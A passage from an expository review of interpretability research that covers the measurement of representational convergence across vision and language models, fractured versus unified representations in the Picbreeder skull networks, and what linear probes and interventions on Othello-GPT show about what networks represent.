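Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph gets a random one, and then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

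$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

so anything that shuffling could easily produce counts as zero, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Before the correction, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

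### How fine is the agreement?

An item's nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very close to it. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images there may be only a few dogs, so any two models that can tell dogs from buildings will find some of the same neighbours for a beagle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models for the same medium had no such drop.

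In a large collection, a vision model can match a photo of a car with others taken from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with others about the same make of car. Both sets of neighbours are sensible, but they differ. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the overlap remained stable as the collection grew. But 1 per cent of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, so agreement at that level may only mean that both models group cars together.

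An overlap of 0.008 is still roughly 12,000 times what chance would give in so large a collection, so it can't be an accident. Koepke and colleagues accept that the agreement is far above chance, but they object that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and these agree only on broad categories.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think that Gröger and colleagues mixed up two differences between neighbour overlap and CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model in a pair, they joined all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total length of links, then counted the links that appeared in both trees. After correction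 for chance, this score also rose with the models' ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap over the 204 pairs was 0.968.

This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. At least half of the links in such a tree always connect an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is partly local too.

The results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a credit between 0 and 1, depending on how well the two models agreed about its length:

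$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to be comparable, and $\tau$ is now the tolerance. The last two columns below give the share of the original agreement that remained.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Credit if one distance is 10% longer | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
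| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is automatic, as You and colleagues point out, and the last row is an extremely strict test. The first row is roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by about 17 per cent, which is far from a complete mismatch. But the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the test became stricter, which was not inevitable. This suggests that better models agree more about which things are similar, without agreeing equally well about how similar they are.

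Researchers also dispute whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. They tested 21 language models against a recent vision model. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between alignment and scores on the MMLU exam was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when they shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a set of mathematical problems had no significant correlation with alignment, which makes sense if the models mainly share knowledge of what things are like. However, each test used only 1,024 pairs, so the results don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

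On the Wikipedia data, Herbst and colleagues report an overlap of 0.143 for the best match between a vision model and a language model, compared with 0.538 for two vision models and about 0.5 for two language models. So even models for the same medium shared only about half their neighbours. With better captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3. That was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a system trained specifically to match pictures with captions.

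### What the models might have in common

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that models that agree on neighbours but not on distances share a list of which things have which attributes. Each thing has only a few of the many possible attributes, and a model represents it roughly as a sum of directions, one for each attribute it has. A beagle might be "animal" plus "furry" plus "has floppy ears". The directions and their strengths differ from model to model, but the beagle's attributes stay the same. Two dogs with many attributes in common will therefore be close together in every good model, while the exact distance depends on how strongly the model weights each attribute.

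To test this, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations from 24 models. Each autoencoder rewrote its representation using at most 128 active entries from a dictionary of 16,384. The rewritten versions usually had more neighbours in common than the originals, especially when one model worked with images and the other with text. Rewriting seems to remove some of what is peculiar to each model. The result supports the proposal but doesn't prove it, because a dictionary entry may not correspond to a real attribute.

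Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models agree more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Sampling error falls with sample size at the same rate, so some of the disagreement between models may be noise that more data would reduce. However, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, while the largest current ones have over a trillion.

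### Similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations

One might think that two networks with almost the same outputs must have similar representations anyway, in which case convergence would tell us little that their scores did not. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that this isn't so. They study networks that calculate the probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ as

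$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation in the last layer and $g(y)$ is a list of numbers for each possible answer. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

For such networks there is an established theorem. Suppose two of them give exactly the same probability to every answer for every input. Suppose also that their representations are diverse, meaning that both $f$ and $g$ vary in every available direction. Then the representations are the same except for an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch:

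$$f(x) = A f'(x)$$

The probabilities then *identify* the representation, because they rule out every alternative that differs in any other way. Diversity requires more possible answers than there are numbers in the representation. Language models easily meet this condition because they choose among tens of thousands of words and word fragments.

The theorem breaks down if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose that one network looks at a photograph of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.998, "cat" 0.0019 and "lorry" 0.0001. A second network also gives "dog" 0.998, but swaps the other two. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

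$$\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)} = 0.0018 \times \log 19 \approx 0.005$$

The difference between the two networks' outputs is tiny, because unlikely answers contribute little to it. But the first network assigns "cat" 19 times the probability of "lorry", while the second assigns "lorry" 19 times the probability of "cat". In the last layer, the first may represent the dog close to the cats and the second may represent it close to the lorries.

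Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the divergence is. They make a second network by rearranging the groups of inputs in the first network's last layer, along with their answers. Each input is still closest to the right answer, but the groups have new neighbours. Increasing the geometric length of the lists $g(y)$ then makes both networks more confident, and the difference between their outputs shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18, while the average correlation between the best-matching directions in the two representations never exceeded 0.001.

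They saw something similar in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with nearly equal losses. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. But these networks represented each image with only two numbers, which leaves little room for ten classes, and their outputs were not close (the divergence was about 1.1). The example shows that networks can perform similarly with different representations, but not that ordinary networks with nearly identical outputs often differ in this way.

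Similar representations do follow if the outputs are close by a stricter measure. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so changes in the probabilities of unlikely answers count too. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the representations have $M$ numbers each, their dissimilarity is at most $2M\varepsilon$, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no relation. The networks must also meet a somewhat stronger diversity condition, and the comparison must include all but one of the possible answers.

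In practice the guarantee is weak. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. Even for the CIFAR-10 networks, where the threshold is 0.25, $\varepsilon$ was about 1.55. In a simple artificial task, though, wider networks had closer outputs by this measure and more similar representations, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument about size.

These results concern only the last layer. Networks can perform well without having similar representations in that layer, so any similarity there must come from the data, the architecture or the training procedure.

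### The world, the data or the architecture?

Huh and colleagues think the ultimate cause of the similarity is reality itself. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models can't show what their representations are about. They rely on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a dog is in view, whenever dog-like patterns of light arrive, and sometimes when there is a horse in bad light. Why does the pattern represent dogs, and not "dogs or badly lit horses"? A second network with the same pattern has the same ambiguity. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the network uses the pattern for, which measures of alignment don't capture. In their view, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

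That weaker claim counts against some kinds of luck. If the same broad pattern appears in run after run, it isn't an accident of the random seed, and it meets one of the conditions for being called structure. But it may still depend on a bad cue, such as Pomerleau's roadside grass.

Li and colleagues' four classifiers may be similar because they all learned from the same photographs. Comparing vision models with language models is a better test, but it doesn't fully remove this problem, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. The two kinds of data also differ in ways that may prevent full convergence. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear transformation can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and expect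 it to persist however large the models become. This counts against full convergence but is compatible with the partial overlap other researchers have measured.

Architecture seems to matter as well. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what will happen next in simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. Each network had a fixed image encoder and a predictor that learned from the encoder's output, and all the predictors had the same design. Most of the encoders were transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but one was a ResNet, an older type. During training, the predictors with transformer encoders mostly became more similar to a reference predictor, which also had a transformer encoder, but the predictor with the ResNet encoder did not.

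The ResNet version was worse at most of the tasks, which could explain why its representation was less similar to the reference. But in the maze it succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more than three of the transformer versions, and its representation was still the least similar. The encoders also differed in size and training method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Still, some of the convergence in other studies may arise because so many current models are transformers.

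A small study of colour by Huh and colleagues is better evidence that some of the structure comes from the world. They measured how often colours occur near each other in photographs, then arranged the colours so that those which often occur together were close. The arrangement was roughly the same as the one they got from language models trained only on text, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. The photographs and the text had little in common except that both were about a world with the same colours. Colour is an easy case, though, because three numbers can specify any colour.

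## Can correct outputs come from disorganised representations?

Networks that resemble one another could still all be badly organised inside, and so could a network with perfect outputs. The best-known example comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026), which compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault as the worse-organised network.

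### Two networks, one skull

Each network draws its picture one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Every hidden unit also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display a unit's entire behaviour as a picture. They can't do the same for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

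The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections, and the visitor chose again from the results. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry. In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared first, then something like a face, and later a skull.

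To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the first one in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, because gradient descent had got stuck on the original, irregular wiring in all three attempts. They then randomised the weights and trained the network for 100,000 steps on all 256 × 256 pixels of the skull. The resulting picture looks identical to the first network's.

The hidden units of the two networks look very different. In the bred network they are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of the unit pictures are distinct, because the others are copies that carry a value forward to a later layer. The trained network has many more distinct patterns, most of them irregular patchworks with fine detail that has little to do with a skull. Its first 12 layers lack symmetry, which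 appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually just distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. They chose which examples to print, but they also published all the others. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem, while in the trained network a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

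The trained network may be organised in a way that single units don't reveal, since a feature can be a combination of many units. Kumar and colleagues redrew the network's activity using the combinations that vary most, and it looked only slightly more organised. They also varied weights in random combinations, which still produced sensible changes in the bred network and distortions in the trained one. But random combinations would probably miss a meaningful combination even if it existed, so this second check is better evidence that the bred network is robust than that the trained one is disorganised.

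### Fracture and entanglement

A representation is *fractured* if the network represents the same thing separately in several places when it could have represented it once and reused it. It is *entangled* if things that should vary independently affect each other, like the apple's size and its stem. Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a *unified factored* representation.

Suppose that the brightness of a picture depends only on the distance from its vertical midline. A unified network could compute that distance and apply one function to it, while a fractured network could have a separate function for each side:

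$$f(x) = g(|x|) \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(x) = \begin{cases} g_1(x) & x < 0 \\ g_2(x) & x \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

If training makes $g_1$ and $g_2$ mirror images of each other, the outputs are the same. But changing a weight in $g$ changes both sides of the picture, while changing one in $g_1$ changes only the left.

The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that ordinary gradient descent tends to produce fractured, entangled representations even when the outputs are right, and that large models may be full of them. Kumar and colleagues expect such representations to harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning, though the skull experiment doesn't measure any of these directly.

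The evidence offered for disorganised representations in large models is mostly odd failures. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time it added 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed all three times to do the same with the words in a sentence. It could also draw a man with an extra thumb, but not an ape with one.

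This is weak evidence, because there were only a few trials of each task and a single shared procedure can also fail on one kind of input. The word task also has an added difficulty, since changing "I" to "we" makes "am" ungrammatical, and this problem doesn't arise with numbers. Better behaviour wouldn't count for much against the hypothesis either. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 may have unified its arithmetic or may just have covered more cases, and only examining the model's internals could show which.

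### How much can a skull tell us?

The trained network learned a single picture, with no held-out data. Two separate halves fit that picture as well as one reused half, so nothing in the loss favoured reuse. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues, without experiments, that training on observations generally does little to favour one such alternative over another. But reuse may well improve the score of a network that has to recognise new photographs. Kumar and colleagues leave for future work whether training on two skulls, or eight, or trillions, would eventually unify the representation.

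The comparison also favours the bred network. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing among pictures made by randomly changing a network, so the bred network's ancestors had passed many rounds of something close to the researchers' test, which varies a weight to see whether the skull survives. The network trained by gradient descent only had to match the pixels. The experiment shows that a much tidier network existed and that gradient descent didn't find it, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

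Kumar and colleagues would probably accept much of this, because they think the route to a solution is what matters. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Those networks were larger and more bloated than the originals, so searching without a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. Earle and colleagues have rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors, which could help show how much depends on human taste. So far the human archive is more varied, and people made bolder jumps between subjects, in one case from a face to an eye to a frog to a car.

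Some critics object that the messy representation may be a good one that people don't understand. Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the paper, answers them on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 316*). He finds the idea implausible because keeping separate things separate is so useful in engineering and evolution, though he says more evidence about large models is needed. His answer is a good reason to want modular networks, but it doesn't show that people can recognise modularity by eye.

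The closest thing to a published reply is *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* by Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), which uses the same pictures. They kept the bred skull network's pattern of connections, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network was partly organised, with many symmetrical units. They also started from a fully connected network and repeatedly deleted one of each pair of nearly identical units in a layer, retraining after each round. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical units. Standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights had no such effect, so it mattered which connections remained.

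Each picture also had a best number of layers, and order declined quickly with more or fewer. Do and colleagues measured order by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. This score is crude, since a weight that does nothing would pass. Even so, the experiments show that gradient descent can produce some order on these pictures, under fairly special conditions. When a single network had to draw three pictures, the order disappeared. This counts against the idea that more examples will unify a representation, although three pictures are very few, and many pictures of skulls would have more in common than these three did.

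### Rewarding orderly representations

If ordinary training doesn't favour order, researchers can change the loss to favour it. A *regulariser* is an addition to training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The most common one, *weight decay*, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) designed one that rewards regular activity directly. Two of the team, Joel Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the skull paper, so this follow-up is not an independent test.

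Their method uses a second network, called a unified factored organiser. It compresses the first network's activity into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The first network trains on

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

so it has to do its task with activity that the organiser can reconstruct, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. Rescaling the activity beforehand stops the network from cheating by making all its activity tiny. The organiser learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best. If it learned from everything, it would adapt to the irregular parts, and the first network would be under less pressure to tidy them up.

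For the butterfly, successful runs produced more regular and symmetrical units than ordinary training did, but the body was slightly less accurate. Results varied with the random seed and the settings.

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, $1/2 = 49$, because $2 \times 49 = 98$, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks typically memorise the training problems quickly and solve the held-out ones only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. The table shows the median number of steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the held-out problems, with the number of successful runs in brackets. Each treatment had eight runs with different random seeds, limited to 150,000 steps with weight decay and 4 million without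 it.

| What the organiser compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no organiser) | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| Each attention link, across problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
| Each hidden unit, across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | no median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's attention, one problem at a time | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| A layer's hidden units, one problem at a time | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

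The best treatment was therefore about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it was 114 times faster than no regulariser, but two of its eight runs failed.

Some of the benefit seems to come from having any bottleneck. An organiser with fixed random weights still made learning two to three times faster when it compressed a whole layer. But when a fixed organiser compressed single attention links, seven of the eight runs failed, so the 12-fold speedup depended on the organiser learning.

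Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Training the organiser takes extra computation, which isn't included in the count of the transformer's steps. The fastest version needs a place for every possible input, so it can't handle large domains, and all versions require sequences of a fixed length. They found their settings by trial and error, and chose a weight decay strength that made the baseline take about 100,000 steps. With a different baseline, the speedup might not be 12-fold.

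These results are good evidence that rewarding regularity can help a network generalise, at least on a task with an exact rule, but they don't show that ordinary training leaves networks disorganised. Sheppard and colleagues' own pictures of a transformer trained with weight decay alone show regular patterns forming gradually and becoming clear by the time it solves the held-out problems. Gradient descent produced these patterns without a reward for regularity, though it took much longer.

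### Looking for fracture in larger networks

Kumar and colleagues say that counting would be fractured if a model counted bricks by one mechanism and apples by another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested something close to this in 46 image networks. Using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres, they measured how a network's representation changes between a picture of two and a similar picture of three. They checked whether the change has a consistent direction within each kind of picture, and whether the direction for one kind also applies to another.

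Every network had a consistent direction for going from two to three within each kind of picture. Between kinds, the direction carried over better than chance in only 46.9 per cent of cases. The figure was 81.7 per cent for "ancient" to "modern" and 18.3 per cent for "dry" to "wet". So partial fracture seems common, but it varies a lot between networks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the similarity between the direction for dots and the change in spheres was 0.05 in a network trained on labelled images and 0.54 in SigLIP, trained on images with text. Networks with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to share them more between kinds.

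Some of this fracture may be reasonable. Nothing about the shape of a written 3 suggests three fingers, and a network trained without text has little basis for connecting them. But this doesn't justify the fracture between dots and spheres. Sonthalia and colleagues examined only the final representation, so two directions that differ there could still come from shared earlier steps.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that language models often store a fact separately for different kinds of task. Facts that a model learned to give in fill-in-the-blank questions reliably became available for open questions too, but facts it learned to pick out in multiple-choice questions appeared late or never when it had to complete a sentence. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for the more optimistic view. It looks for the part of the model's activity that varies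 with each independent factor in the data, and tests whether these parts are perpendicular. If they are, the model can change one factor without disturbing the others, so the factors are not entangled.

Sheppard and colleagues also find the evidence on language models mixed. Several groups have found that models represent counting, colours and the days of the week along smooth, simple curves or surfaces, which looks like good organisation. But GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. This finding is about behaviour, so it has the same weakness as the chickens and ducks example. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have orderly representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data is scarce, but they haven't tested this.

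## What can a probe show about what a network represents?

Researchers often test whether a network represents something, such as the number of objects in a picture or the truth of a sentence, by training a probe to predict it from the network's internal activity. Many claims about what language models represent rest mainly on a probe's high score, so it matters why the probe scores well.

### How a probe works

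Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. We run sentences through the model without changing its weights, and record the list of numbers it produces for each word at some layer. People have labelled the words as nouns, verbs and so on. We train the probe to predict these labels from the numbers, then test it on sentences it was not trained on.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the list of numbers $h$ by a table of weights $A$, adds a constant for each label, and picks the label with the highest total in

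$$A h + b$$

Each label therefore has its own direction, and the probe measures how far the activity points in that direction. A nonlinear probe has hidden units between the activity and the labels, so it is itself a small neural network.

For labels, the score is usually accuracy. For quantities such as latitude, it is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the quantity}}$$

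which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

A high probe score can mislead for three reasons. The probe may have learned the task itself, the input may already reveal the answer, or the network may not use the information the probe detects.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can learn a task by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. Then they made up a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with language. A probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

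$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was hardly any better at the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting its hidden units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

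Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer's small advantage may just mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. The control task is also strange. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, which makes pure memorising the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted the paper's other tests, and questions the assumption that a representation can't help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead scoring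 a probe by how briefly the labels can be encoded with its help, so that the probe's complexity counts against it.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying internal activity from a step of a model's reasoning would lead to the right answer. Copying from early steps worked more often than copying from late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the step. To control for this, the labels were shuffled among examples from the same step. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

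### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a very selective probe can score highly because the answer is easy to work out from the input. If a model reads the words "Iowa's Dallas County", a probe can roughly locate the county without a map of America.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with two reference points. The *floor* is the score that ordinary prediction methods can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

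$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a probe scores 0.6. If the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, then

$$U = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0.5} = 0.25$$

so the probe recovers 25 per cent of the headroom. If the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.65, the same score recovers about 92 per cent. If a probe scores below the floor, $U$ is negative.

The floor and ceiling can also change with the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. The right weight for a study depends on its own sampling error, which the network received, and on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network had to infer. Garg probed for the total weight of the studies. On data where sampling error mattered more, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, because the variation between studies was harder to infer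 from the results, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but this need not mean the representation was worse, because the share of the headroom went from 78 to 82 per cent.

The result depends on what counts as a simple description of the input, and Garg recommends deciding this before looking at the probe's score. A better prediction method might also raise the floor and lower $U$.

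### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can find information that plays no part in the behaviour researchers care about. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes both speech and text. A trained classifier could judge the emphasis on words with 84.2 per cent accuracy from the part of the model that encodes sound, and 76.5 per cent from its language model. But Qwen2-Audio couldn't do the task properly when the researchers asked it directly. The model may still use the information for something else.

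The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* why a correlation isn't enough to show that a network represents something. A network that predicts its data efficiently will almost inevitably contain something that correlates with whatever produced the data. Drawing on other philosophers' criteria, they count this as a representation only if it helps to cause the relevant behaviour and the network exploits it in a way that explains the network's success. Testing whether it meets these criteria requires intervening on the network.

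A quantity that can be decoded perfectly with a linear probe may account for only a small part of the network's activity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt measured how large a part in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) by predicting the activity from the quantity, the reverse of what a probe does. In a simulation, they trained networks to recover two hidden coordinates. The coordinates could be decoded perfectly whether or not training included weight decay, but they explained 99 per cent of the variation in activity with weight decay and only 78 per cent without it.

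They also check whether the strongest patterns in the activity match the quantity, and whether a probe still works on pictures in a different style. By these tests, the representations in six image networks fell well short of consisting mainly of the factors behind the pictures. Those factors may still matter to the networks, since a small part of the activity can have a large effect on the output.

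### A network that has only seen lists of moves

The best-known use of probes combines them with interventions. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on each square isn't enough to know its current colour.

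In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They gave the network each game as a list of squares, without the rules or any description of the board, including which squares were next to each other. It learned to predict the next move, and on new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

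This wasn't because it had memorised the games. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top choice was still an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. They concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. This conclusion was open to doubt because a nonlinear probe can compute part of the board state itself.

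In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The researchers instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

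A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let $t$ be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Finally, let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Then

$$c = m \times t$$

If the network has a direction for $m$, its representation of a black disc has one sign along that direction on black's turns and the opposite sign on white's. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to multiply $m$ by $t$. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear probe can only add them.

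Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. The rules of the game are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful for finding legal moves than "black" and "white", the obvious categories for someone watching. Hill objected similarly to looking for a wet-nose node, but here researchers did find the network's own categories, and people can easily understand them.

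*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the state of its disc as separate concepts and finds that the probe directions for different squares share structure. This counts against the kind of fracture that Kumar and colleagues suspect.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues edited it:

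1. Give the network the first part of a game, and choose a disc to flip.
2. Change the network's activity by gradient descent until the probe reports the other colour for that disc. Repeat this at each later layer, because the network would otherwise bring back information about the original board.
3. Compare the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Count the illegal moves it includes and the legal ones it misses.

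Judged against the new board, the network's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Li and colleagues also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc from the board reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. These results are more convincing than the earlier ones because adding a fixed direction leaves less room for accidental side effects than a search by gradient descent.

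The board representation does not explain everything the network does, though. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board representation late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several ways of finding moves, including simpler ones that work when the board is nearly full.

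A network trained to predict only the next move keeps track of the whole board, possibly because the information helps it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested "myopic" training, which does not reward activity at one move for helping to predict later ones. The resulting network represented the board much less well, but it also predicted moves less well and its training was less stable, so the result is only suggestive.

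### How much of the board is in the moves?

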